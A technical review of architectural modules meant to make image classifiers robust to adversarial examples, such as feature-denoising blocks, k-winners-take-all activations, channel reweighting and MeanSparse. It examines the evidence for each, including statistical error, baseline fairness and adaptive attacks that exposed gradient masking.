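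These effects are as large as the gains designers claim for their modules. For instance, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a plug-in activation module adds 4.99 points to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, on a measure labeled ensemble accuracy. That gain may well be real, but a badly chosen weight decay in the baseline could produce one just as large.

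Copying the baseline's training recipe exactly can also be unfair to the module. When Pang and colleagues tried activation functions such as tanh and ELU, the standard weight decay made the networks much worse, so they used a value ten times smaller. A fairer comparison tries the same number of settings for each network on the validation images. Testing more than one network size is also useful, because smooth activations helped ResNet-18 more than the wide networks, and a module could easily show the same pattern.

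### Telling a gain from chance

If a network classifies a share p of n attacked test images correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points on CIFAR-10's full test set of 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 1,000 images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test set to save compute, which gives a standard error of about 1 point. If two networks are tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is √2 times that of a single network, or 2.2 points. A gain of four points would then be less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

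Testing both networks on the same images measures the gain more precisely than testing them on separate images, because most images are easy for both or hard for both. Suppose that, of n attacked images, b are classified correctly only with the module and c only without it. The gain in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n. With b = 600, c = 500 and n = 10,000, the gain is 1.0 point and the standard error is 0.33, which is fairly convincing. With the same proportions on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.05 points, slightly more than the gain.

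This calculation leaves out the randomness of training. Starting weights, image order and the random starts of PGD differ from run to run, so the result does too. Pang and colleagues tried six warm-up schedules, which raise the learning rate or the attack budget gradually at the start of training, and found little effect. Accuracy under AutoAttack still ranged from 48.12% to 48.48%, compared with 48.51% without warm-up. A single run is therefore weak evidence for a gain of less than half a point, even on the full test set.

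Training both networks several times with different random seeds and comparing the averages gives a more precise estimate of what the module adds. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.57 points. Five runs of each network reduce that to 0.25 points.

A gain may also depend on the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten models they ranked moved by at least two places. A model with the module may outperform the same model without it at the usual budget but do worse at a slightly larger one, so the comparison should cover accuracy across the full range of budgets.

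### Attacking the module during training

A network can't learn to resist adversarial examples that its training attack misses. If a module makes gradients unreliable, training can even lower the training loss by making adversarial examples harder for that attack to find, while the worst-case loss stays the same.

A mild version of this problem appears in Pang and colleagues' tests of a shortcut that ends the training attack early. On ResNet-18, one version raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56% and barely changed accuracy under ten-step PGD, which went from 53.58% to 53.22%. An evaluator who measured only these two accuracies would have called the shortcut an improvement, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to 46.04%.

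Adding a module can remove nearly all the robustness that adversarial training provides. RobustBench cites an adaptive evaluation in which an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the k-winners-take-all activation had 0.16% accuracy. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached about 48% with plain adversarial training.

The training attack therefore needs the same adaptations as the test attack, such as BPDA or EOT. BPDA adds little computation per step. EOT can add a lot, because ten PGD steps with ten noise draws each require about 100 gradient computations per batch instead of 10. Counting the weight update, this is roughly nine times the computation of ordinary adversarial training, and a compute-matched baseline should get that extra training too.

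### What the strongest models use

RobustBench ranks its models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's 2026 survey of the leaderboard date from 2024. These are the top five at ε = 8/255:

| Rank | Network | Synthetic training images | AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% | 73.71% |
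| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 300 million | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 70.69% |

The top-ranked model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, is a plain wide residual network. MeanSparse, an operator inserted into a trained network to suppress small variations in its features, seemed to add 1.6 points, but an attack with BPDA lowered its score below that of the original network. Bunzel uses only AutoAttack and therefore names the MeanSparse model as the most robust. The fourth-ranked model, which has a modified architecture, scores 0.38 points more than the plain network in fifth place, a difference of less than one standard error.

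Most of the progress on RobustBench came from changes other than added modules. Mądry and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 scores 44.04%, almost 30 points below the current leader. Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% with the same architecture, so better training settings account for about eight points of that gap. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, reached 57.14% without extra data.

Synthetic images then raised that architecture's score to 64.20% with 1 million images, 66.10% with 100 million, and 70.69% with 50 million from a better image generator. The recipes also differed in other ways, so the 13.6-point gain isn't purely an effect of data. Bartoldson and colleagues added the last three points, about one by dividing the previous amount of compute better between network size and data, and about two by using more compute. Their formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, even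 with unlimited data of perfect quality.

On ImageNet, the top models are also large standard architectures. In the copy of RobustBench's tables kept by Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of research software, the top model at ε = 4/255 is a Swin-L, a type of vision transformer, with 59.68% robust accuracy. It ranks first because of a different pretraining method. The second-ranked model, also a Swin-L, has 59.56%. RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, so the two differ by six images.

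Work outside the leaderboard has scaled adversarial training further. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained an unmodified vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a web collection of over a billion images, and beat the previous ImageNet ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points.

Small design changes can still help. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that changing the training scheme and using a few convolutions in place of the layer that cuts an image into patches markedly improved robustness. On the leaderboard, a ConvNeXt-B with the convolutions scores 0.3 points more than one without, and a ConvNeXt-L with them scores 0.8 points less. These differences don't isolate the effect of the convolutions, because the models come from different teams with different recipes.

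The *RobustBench* leaderboard, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only defenses that generally have nonzero gradients, use no randomness at test time and contain no optimization loop, because defenses that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. The rules exclude random layers and probably some equation-solving layers, so the absence of such a module from the top ranks doesn't show that it failed.

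## Feature-denoising blocks

A feature-denoising block is a filter that smooths the features inside a network. It contains no randomness or loops, and gradients pass through it normally, so a white-box attack needs no special tools. The best-known version comes from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* by Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018). They also tested an inert version of the block, which makes the source of the gain in robustness easier to identify than usual.

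### From small pixel changes to noisy features

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps. Each map, or channel, is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the network detects one pattern at each location. Xie and colleagues compared these maps for clean and attacked versions of the same photographs, using the middle layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. In one example, an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 16 on a 256-level scale makes the network label a digital clock as a space heater. The feature map for the clean image is active mainly around informative parts of the picture, while the one for the attacked image is also active in many irrelevant places.

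These were only examples. Xie and colleagues found it hard to compare the amount of noise between networks, because adding a block and retraining changes the size of all the features. Within a single network it is easier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the relative disturbance at layer l as

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

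where f_l(x) is the layer's output for the clean image and f_l(x′) its output for the altered one. They had trained a separate network to clean up attacked images before classification. At a budget of 16, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8%. The leftover noise grew from layer to layer, and near the output it was almost as large as if nobody had cleaned the image. Growth like this doesn't take much. A disturbance of 2% that grows by 30% per layer reaches 28% after ten layers.

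Some of this growth is unavoidable, since an attack can't change the predicted class without substantially changing the activations in the last layers. Noisy feature maps could therefore be a symptom of a successful attack, and smoothing them might not stop one.

Liao and colleagues got much better results, 69.2% on the same images, by training the denoiser to restore the classifier's logits instead of the pixels. But the attacks in that test were computed without taking the denoiser into account. *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) describes a later denoiser of this type and reports that it stops protecting the classifier when attackers have full access to the defense. Xie and colleagues put the filter inside the classifier and trained the whole network on attacks computed with the filter in place.

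### Inside the block

The block has three parts: a denoising operation, a 1×1 convolution and a skip connection. If xᵢ is the list of channel values at location i and yᵢ is the filtered version, the output is

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

The 1×1 convolution W is a learned matrix that mixes the channels at each location separately. The skip connection adds the original features back. Filtering removes useful signal along with noise, so these two parts let the network learn how much of the filtered version to use.

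The operation that worked best was non-local means, a method from image processing. It replaces the features at each location with a weighted average over all N locations in the map:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

The weight f is larger for locations with similar features. In the Gaussian form,

$$f(x_i, x_j) = e^{\theta(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}, \qquad C(x) = \sum_j f(x_i, x_j)$$

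where θ and φ are learned 1×1 convolutions and d is the number of channels. These weights always sum to 1, and they are the same as the self-attention weights in a transformer. The dot-product form is simpler, with f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = xᵢᵀxⱼ and C(x) = N, and has no learned parameters.

Suppose a map has four locations and two channels. Three locations lie on the object and should have the features (2, 0), but an attack has changed the third to (2, 1). The fourth is background, with features (0, 2). Leaving out θ and φ, the dot products of the third location with all four are 4, 4, 5 and 2. The Gaussian form turns these into weights of about 0.23, 0.23, 0.47 and 0.06, and the filtered features are (1.89, 0.59). The second channel, which should be zero, has shrunk from 50% of the first to 31%. A plain average of the four locations would give (1.5, 0.75), leaving the second channel at 50% of the first.

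The dot-product form gives (6.5, 2.25). Its weights don't sum to 1, so all the values grow, but the disturbance falls to 35% of the signal. The skip connection undoes part of the improvement. If W leaves the Gaussian result unchanged, the block outputs (3.89, 1.59), and the disturbance rises back to 41%. Unless W is trained to cancel the noise, the block only reduces it relative to the signal.

Xie and colleagues also tried three local filters. A bilateral filter uses the same kinds of weights as non-local means, but only over a small neighborhood, such as 3×3 locations. A mean filter takes the unweighted average of the neighborhood, and a median filter takes the middle value in each channel, which discards isolated outliers.

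### The gain on ImageNet

The main experiment used a ResNet-152 with four blocks, one at the end of each of its four stages. During training, 30 steps of PGD with ε = 16 (out of 256) pushed each image toward a wrong class chosen at random, and the network trained only on the attacked images. This took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs, even without the blocks. The test attack also aimed at random classes and covered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

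| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 10 steps | Accuracy, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.32% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four Gaussian non-local blocks | 65.30% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

With 50,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the choice of images can't explain gains of more than 3 points. Random variation in training probably can't either, although the paper reports repeated runs only for ordinary training, where three runs differed by less than 0.1 points.

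The 2,000-step results are more reliable because the 10-step attack, with steps of size ε/10, could stop before crossing the box of allowed perturbations. By 2,000 steps, the attack had nearly stopped improving. Between 10 and 2,000 steps, accuracy fell by 13.3 points without the blocks and 13.1 points with them, so the blocks don't seem to have made the gradients less useful to the attacker.

### Taking the filter out

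Adding four blocks to a ResNet-152 also makes the network larger. To control for this, Xie and colleagues trained a network with inert blocks, which lack only the filter and have exactly as many parameters as the blocks with mean, median or dot-product filters. They trained another with four extra standard residual blocks, known as bottleneck blocks. Under white-box attacks of up to 100 steps, networks with any type of denoising block did better than both controls.

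The denoising filter works only with the block's 1×1 convolution and skip connection. Removing the 1×1 convolution from the non-local block lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 36.8% under the 100-step attack. Under the 10-step attack, accuracy fell to 52.1%, slightly below that of the network with no denoising blocks. Without the skip connection, the network didn't train.

For their black-box test, Xie and colleagues used the five best attacks from the 2017 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. The perturbation budget was 32, twice the training budget.

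| ResNet-152 with | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| No added blocks | 43.1% |
| Four inert blocks | 44.1% |
| Four dot-product non-local blocks | 46.2% |
| Four Gaussian non-local blocks | 46.4% |
| A Gaussian non-local block after every residual block | 49.5% |

The dot-product blocks added 3.1 points. Inert blocks alone added 1.0, so the filter accounts for the other 2.1. Local filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, no better than the inert blocks, so only the non-local filters helped in this test. The last row has no inert counterpart, and some of its extra gain may come from the many added layers.

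A network with non-local blocks also won the defense track of CAAD 2018. It correctly classified 50.6% of a secret set of images against all 48 competing attacks. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other entry scored below 10%. The 2017 winner, the denoiser from Liao and colleagues, scored 0.04% against the five older attacks under the same rule. But the 2018 result is weak evidence of the blocks' effect, because the winning entry used a different base network, ResNeXt-101, and no version without the blocks competed.

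### How much the training recipe contributed

The paper's abstract compares the 55.7% with 27.9% for the best earlier method, adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits for clean and attacked images. The denoising blocks account for only 3.2 points of this difference. A plain ResNet-101 trained with Xie and colleagues' recipe already reached 49.7%, 21.8 points above the earlier method, and the deeper ResNet-152 added 2.8 more. The 21.8-point gain reflects both the recipe and the base network, because the earlier result came from a different one.

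Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, used the same training code to study what affects robustness. A ResNet-152 trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images had 20.9% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack. Leaving out the clean images raised this to 39.2%, while keeping them and adding logit pairing raised it only to 23.0%.

They traced the harm done by the clean images to batch normalization, a layer that rescales features using averages over the current batch during training and stored averages during testing. Clean and attacked images have different averages, so the averages of a mixed batch fit neither. Making this layer behave the same way in training and testing added another 3.0 points without a new module, almost as much as the 3.4 points from the denoising blocks.

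### Noise removal or a better fit

Adding the blocks raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy by 3 points, nearly as much as the 3.4-point gain under the 2,000-step attack. This suggests that the blocks do more than remove an attacker's noise, which would make little difference on clean images. Without the blocks, accuracy under attack was 63% of clean accuracy. At the same ratio, the higher clean accuracy alone would have raised accuracy under attack to 41.1%. By this rough estimate, just over half of the 3.4-point gain reflects better classification in general, and the rest reflects better resistance to the attack.

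The blocks give no such benefit under ordinary training. A ResNet-152 trained on clean images scored 78.91% without them and 79.08% with them, and inert blocks did about as well. Xie and colleagues argue that this fits the denoising explanation, since clean images have no adversarial noise to remove. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that a ResNet-152 may have enough capacity for clean images but too little for attacked ones. Xie and Yuille found that making a ResNet-152 deeper hardly improves ordinary accuracy but keeps raising robust accuracy, even at 638 layers. In the smaller ResNet-50, non-local blocks did improve ordinary accuracy, by 0.7 points.

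The inert blocks rule out the simplest version of the capacity explanation, because they have the same number of parameters as several of the denoising blocks. Unlike the filters, though, they can't move information between locations. The bottleneck blocks are a better control for this, since a standard one includes a 3×3 convolution that combines neighboring locations without having to smooth them. They did worse than even the mean filter under white-box attack, which is fairly good evidence that smoothing itself helps. The question is still open for non-local blocks, because they combine information from the whole image and neither control does that.

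### Untargeted attacks

All the white-box figures so far come from attacks that target a random class, which are easier to resist than untargeted attacks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them very similar. A targeted attack may have to make the model classify a terrier as an aircraft carrier, but an untargeted attack can succeed if the model predicts another breed of terrier.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, ran an untargeted attack that maximizes the logit margin. They attacked Xie and colleagues' published networks at ε = 16/255 and trained their own versions, with and without the blocks, at ε = 4/255.

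| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | ResNet-152 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | With denoising blocks | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| 4/255 | ResNet-152 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255 | With denoising blocks | 69.7% | 38.9% |

The robust accuracy of 42.6% at the larger budget therefore greatly overestimated what the network can withstand. The blocks' advantage also nearly disappears. Qin and colleagues tested 1,000 images, so the blocks were ahead by 12 images at the larger budget and behind by 8 at the smaller one. Either difference could easily be due to chance, and at 4/255 the sample is too small to rule out a real gain of 2 or 3 points.

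The larger perturbation budget, 16/255, may not be a sensible test. In the attacked images, Qin and colleagues saw what appeared to be parts of objects from other classes, and they suspect that this budget is too large.

Other tests of the published network can't isolate the effect of the blocks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) found the network the most robust of eight ImageNet models under untargeted white-box attacks and attributed this to its adversarial training. None of the other seven was the same network without the blocks. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports that its transfer attack was less effective against this network, possibly because the attack's perturbation budget was no larger than the one used in training. There seems to be no published AutoAttack result for the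 network.

*When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) compares networks with and without denoising blocks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Under 100-step PGD, the blocks raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 45.10% to 45.82%, and that of RobNet-large, a network found by automated search, from 49.24% to 49.97%. On 10,000 images, these gains of 0.7 points are barely larger than the standard error of each figure, though the similar improvement in both networks is mildly encouraging. Clean accuracy rose by 5.5 points in RobNet-large but only 0.4 in ResNet-18. The comparison did not include inert blocks, so the filter may not be the cause of any of these gains.

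### Later filters

Attention, the operation inside the Gaussian block, has since become standard. The top ImageNet models on RobustBench are transformers, which use attention throughout. They also differ from older networks in size and pretraining, so their high ranking doesn't show that attention makes a network robust.

Researchers have also kept designing modules that clean up features. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* compares several of them on CIFAR-10. FPCM adjusts the low- and high-frequency parts of feature maps separately. FSR splits features into robust and non-robust parts and tries to repair the non-robust ones, and FTA2C refines this by aligning the features of clean and attacked images. EMFF estimates how uncertain the features are and uses the estimate to correct them. The paper's own module, A3, rescales whole channels, an approach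 that the next section covers. These are the AutoAttack results at ε = 8/255 with plain adversarial training:

| Module | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.28% | 48.18% |
| FPCM | 46.14% | 47.36% |
| FSR | 45.92% | 48.80% |
| EMFF | 45.84% | 49.10% |
| FTA2C | 45.42% | 48.10% |
| A3 | 47.28% | 51.62% |

Apart from A3, no module gains more than 2 points on the small network or 1 point on the wide one, and FPCM makes the wide one worse. FTA2C nearly doubles the number of parameters in ResNet-18 for a gain of 1.1 points.

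The paper also includes a test that would have been useful for Xie and colleagues' blocks. After training a ResNet-18 with A3, the researchers switched the module off and attacked the network again. It still scored 46.72% under AutoAttack, so 2.4 of the 3.0 points that A3 had added must have come from training, which also used two extra loss terms. Switching the module on raised accuracy by 7.1 points under 20-step PGD, from 51.56% to 58.66%, but by only 0.56 points under AutoAttack, so most of the apparent improvement under PGD was probably PGD failing to find adversarial examples.

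The baselines in this comparison are also weak. Pang and colleagues trained the same two networks without any module, and both scored higher under AutoAttack than either network does here with any module. The weight decay was the same, so the difference must come from another part of the training recipe, perhaps when training stopped.

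## Sparse activations and channel selection

Denoising blocks smooth the features inside a network, while another family of modules keeps some features and switches off or shrinks the rest. As with denoising, the reasoning is that an attack activates many features that a clean image does not, so a network that relies on fewer features should give the attacker fewer to exploit. However, a hard on/off choice can flip when the input barely changes, and a gradient contains no information about the flip.

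### Keeping the k largest values

The most radical module of this kind is the k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activation function from Xiao and colleagues. Most networks use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and passes positive ones on. k-WTA takes a layer's whole output y, keeps the k largest values and sets all the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

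A convolutional layer ranks the outputs from all channels and locations together. Because layers differ in size, Xiao and colleagues fixed the fraction of outputs kept, which they call the sparsity ratio γ, rather than the number k. At γ = 0.1, a layer with 10,000 outputs keeps the largest 1,000.

If a layer outputs (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10) and k is 2, the function passes on (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If the third value rises by 0.02, it exceeds the second, and the function passes on (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0). If the next layer computes a score with the weights (1, −1, −3, 1), this swap lowers the score from 0.40 to −0.63. With ReLU, the same rise would lower the score by only 0.06.

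The gradient does not reflect the swap, because the derivative of the score with respect to the third value is exactly zero while that value is switched off. An attacker who follows the gradient to lower the score will reduce the first value, raise the second and leave the third alone. Raising the second value makes the swap less likely.

The jump is roughly the value at which the two competitors tie (0.5 here) times the difference between their weights (2 here). With a smaller γ, a feature needs a higher value to win, so ties happen at higher values and the jumps tend to be larger.

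### Why jumps might stop attackers but not training

Xiao and colleagues supported the design with two theorems. The first is about how close together the jumps are. Take a layer with m inputs, l outputs and random weights. If

$$l \ge \Omega\Big(\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\Big)$$

then, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, the set of winners changes whenever the input moves sideways by at least √β times its own length. (Only sideways movement counts, because scaling the whole input up or down leaves the winners the same.) Leaving aside the logarithm, a layer four times as wide changes its winners after half the distance. In a deep network, a swap in an early layer also changes the input to every later layer, where it may set off more swaps. An attacker's step will therefore almost always cross several jumps, and the gradient at the starting point describes only the small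 piece of the function before the first one.

Training also needs gradients, but with respect to the weights. According to the second theorem, any two training images that aren't scaled copies of each other probably share no winners in a wide enough layer. Training can then adjust the weights that matter for one image almost independently of those for another. In practice the winners overlap somewhat, but each weight update changes the winners for only a few images, and the training loss sums over all images, so the jumps have little effect on the total. Xiao and colleagues report no difficulty training these networks, although for γ below 0.2 they started with a larger γ and lowered it in small steps, training for two epochs after each.

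They also expected BPDA to fail because they knew of no smooth function that approximates a k-WTA network. They argued that even if one existed for a single layer, its errors would build up quickly over many layers.

Their main tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of their five attacks:

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
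|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 91.7% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 81.4% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |

A gain of seven points over plain adversarial training would be remarkable for a change of activation function alone. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the same comparison showed a gain of 14 points. But accuracy under attack rises as γ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, as one would also expect if larger jumps were only making the attacks less effective.

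### The attack that averaged out the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues found several gaps in these tests. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and no plot showed how accuracy changes with the budget. The only black-box attacks were transfer attacks. Xiao and colleagues considered an independently trained copy of the target the strongest possible source for these. But a copy that uses k-WTA has the same jumps, so gradient attacks on it have the same problem as those on the original. Two networks with the same architecture can also differ a great deal internally if they start from different random weights.

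To develop the new attack, Tramèr and colleagues first examined the loss while running ordinary PGD for 400 steps. The loss rose and fell without a reliable trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then moved the input along a random direction, changing it by at most 0.1%, and plotted the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. The gap stayed nearly constant between sudden jumps to new values. The gradient was accurate within each flat stretch but gave no information about the gap beyond it.

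This suggested measuring the slope over a much wider region. At every step, they drew 20,000 random perturbations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the whole budget, and averaged the results into one direction. They used the perturbations in pairs, x + δ and x − δ, and ran the attack for 100 steps. Accuracy fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0% on the ordinary ResNet-18, and from 50.0% (the claimed figure, as given by Tramèr and colleagues) to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one.

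The attack's printed formula averages gradients, but the accompanying text describes finite differences, which compare values of the loss. The distinction matters to anyone reusing the attack on a network with jumps, because gradients and their averages leave out the jumps, while a finite difference includes any jump between the two points it compares. In the four-number example, the score is 0.40 when the third value is 0.45 and −0.69 when it is 0.53, so the slope between these points is about −14. The derivatives at the same points are 0 and −3, which average −1.5. Both results have the right sign here, but if the second weight were −5 instead of −1, the swap would raise the score, and only the finite difference would be positive.

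The attack tries 2 million random perturbations per image, but attacks that need less computation also do considerable damage. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained k-WTA network with a different architecture, DenseNet-121. Its accuracy is 18.50% under standard AutoAttack and 7.40% after one run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack, which uses only the class scores. Restarts probably help because a jagged function gives an attacker many chances to find a wrong label. If one in a thousand of the flat stretches within the perturbation budget had the wrong label, and an attacker landed on them at random, 5,000 queries would find a wrong one more than 99% of the time.

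Tramèr and colleagues left two other attacks as exercises. One is to find the smooth approximation that Xiao and colleagues thought unlikely. The other is to build adversarial examples on a version of the network with a larger γ and smaller jumps, then transfer them to the sparser one. A similar transfer had already worked against stochastic activation pruning, which switches neurons off at random.

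### How k-WTA undid adversarial training

The adversarially trained k-WTA network was far less robust than an adversarially trained ReLU network because its training attack missed most of the adversarial examples. The attack relied on gradients that were useless beyond a tiny distance, so the network trained mostly on images with nearly random noise added. It learned to classify those images correctly, and its training loss looked normal, but it never trained on the much more harmful perturbations within the same budget.

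The jumps may also make the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the logits of a k-WTA network fluctuate so much that adversarial examples could appear where a ReLU network would be confidently correct. Robustness requires the network to give the same label everywhere within the perturbation budget. Xiao and colleagues show in their first theorem that the winners change with almost any small change to the input. This makes adversarial examples harder to search for, but if anything it makes the network more sensitive to its input.

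Adversarial training could in principle use the averaged attack instead. With ten steps per image and 20,000 perturbations per step, each image would need 200,000 evaluations each time it was used, compared with ten for ordinary PGD. Averaging over fewer perturbations might be enough for training, but checking this would require testing with the full attack.

### Attacks from an ordinary substitute

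k-WTA might still protect a model whose weights are secret, even if white-box attackers can break it. Mahmood and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56 and no adversarial training. The attacker's substitute network uses ReLU activations, so its output has no jumps and ordinary gradients work on it.

In one version of the test, the attacker had all the training images with their original labels but couldn't query the model. Under an untargeted attack that adds momentum to PGD, the undefended network classified 38.4% of the adversarial examples correctly, and k-WTA added 0.1 points. Across six untargeted attacks, the effect of k-WTA ranged from a 7-point gain to an 8-point loss. In another version, the attacker had only 1% of the training images but could query the defended model for labels. This attacker was much weaker. The undefended network classified 79.3% of the examples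 correctly under the same momentum attack, and k-WTA lowered that by 1.8 points. Mahmood and colleagues found that k-WTA did about as well as no defense or slightly worse in almost all cases.

Xiao and colleagues had reported a large advantage for k-WTA in a similar setting. Against attacks transferred from a VGG-19 network, the ordinary k-WTA network had 62.6% accuracy and the ReLU network had 18.9%. The two studies used different source and target networks, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. But an advantage that depends on the attacker's choice of substitute is a weak defense, because the attacker can try several.

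The k-WTA network's clean accuracy was also 5.3 points lower than the undefended network's. Mahmood and colleagues attribute this to the two networks' different software libraries. That may partly explain the gap, but in Xiao and colleagues' own tests, k-WTA lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points at γ = 0.1 with ordinary training, so the activation function probably contributes.

### Reweighting whole channels

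Later modules select channels more gently, multiplying each one by a weight that reflects how useful it is for the predicted class. They were designed from the start for adversarially trained networks.

Bai and colleagues (2021) developed channel-wise activation suppression after comparing activations from clean and attacked images. Attacked images produced larger activations that were spread more evenly over the channels. Adversarial training corrected the size but not the even spread, so channels that matter little for the true class stayed active. The module averages each channel over the whole feature map and feeds these averages to a small auxiliary classifier inside the network. This linear classifier has one weight per channel for each class. During training, the module multiplies the channels by the weights for the true class. At test time, the true class is unavailable, so the module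 uses the weights for the class that the auxiliary classifier predicts.

Suppose three channels have average activations of (0.7, 0.6, 0.4). The auxiliary weights are (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) for "cat" and (0.2, 0.3, 1.5) for "dog". The scores are 1.42 for cat and 0.92 for dog, so the module multiplies each channel by its cat weight. The averages become (0.84, 0.54, 0.04), which nearly eliminates the third channel, the one that mostly supports "dog".

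If an attacker can shift the averages to (0.5, 0.4, 0.7), the scores become 1.03 for cat and 1.27 for dog. The module then applies the dog weights, which change the averages to (0.10, 0.12, 1.05). This suppresses the evidence for the correct class and amplifies the evidence for the wrong one. The auxiliary classifier is therefore an obvious target, but an attack on the final output alone could easily miss it, because the switch between the two sets of weights is as abrupt as a change of winners in k-WTA. A fair test adds the auxiliary classifier's loss to the attack and tries several relative weights for the two losses.

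Channel-wise importance-based feature selection, by Yan and colleagues (2021), reduces the dependence on one early guess. A small probe network makes a preliminary prediction, and the module measures how strongly each channel affects the probe's few highest class scores, not just the top one. It then turns these measurements into non-negative weights that scale down channels with a harmful or negligible effect. If an attack has pushed the true class into second place, its channels may still be kept. But the probe is again part of the defense, so the attack has to include it.

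Feature separation and recalibration, by Kim and colleagues (2023), works on individual activations. One small network produces a mask that divides the features into a robust and a non-robust part. Another adjusts the non-robust part so that it helps predict the correct class again, and the module adds the two parts together. Kim and colleagues reasoned that switching off the non-robust features throws away useful information. In the previous section's comparison of later filters, where it appears as FSR, it gained less than 2 points under AutoAttack, and a better choice of weight decay can add more than that.

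RobustBench lists none of these three modules for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so they lack the kind of outside check that exposed the weaknesses of k-WTA. AutoAttack also does not adapt to an auxiliary classifier or a probe, so the true gains could be smaller than its results suggest.

### MeanSparse and its flat regions

*MeanSparse* (2024) inserts a new operator next to the activation functions of an adversarially trained network, without retraining it. The comparison with a baseline is unusually clean because the networks with and without the operator have exactly the same weights.

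The operator removes small deviations from a channel's average. For each channel, it uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the channel's values over the training data. With a chosen constant α, it transforms each value a as follows:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The "sparse" in the name refers to the deviations a − μ, many of which the operator sets to zero. The argument for the operator is that small deviations carry little information about the image but give an attacker many places to hide a perturbation. Removing them should therefore weaken the attack with little loss of clean accuracy.

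If a channel has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and α is 0.2, every value between 0.38 and 0.42 becomes 0.40. If an attacker moves a feature from 0.39 to 0.41, the rest of the network receives the same input as before. If the values are normally distributed, about 16% fall within this band, and the attacker can affect the output through those values only by pushing them outside the band.

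However, pushing values out of the band may not be hard. Once a value passes 0.42, the operator returns it unchanged, so a move from 0.39 to 0.43 has nearly the same effect as it would without the operator. The attacker loses only the difference between 0.39 and 0.40. Inside the band, the output is flat and the gradient is zero, so the gradient doesn't show a gradient attack that a slightly larger push would work. The apparent robustness could come partly from blocked perturbations and partly from this missing gradient information.

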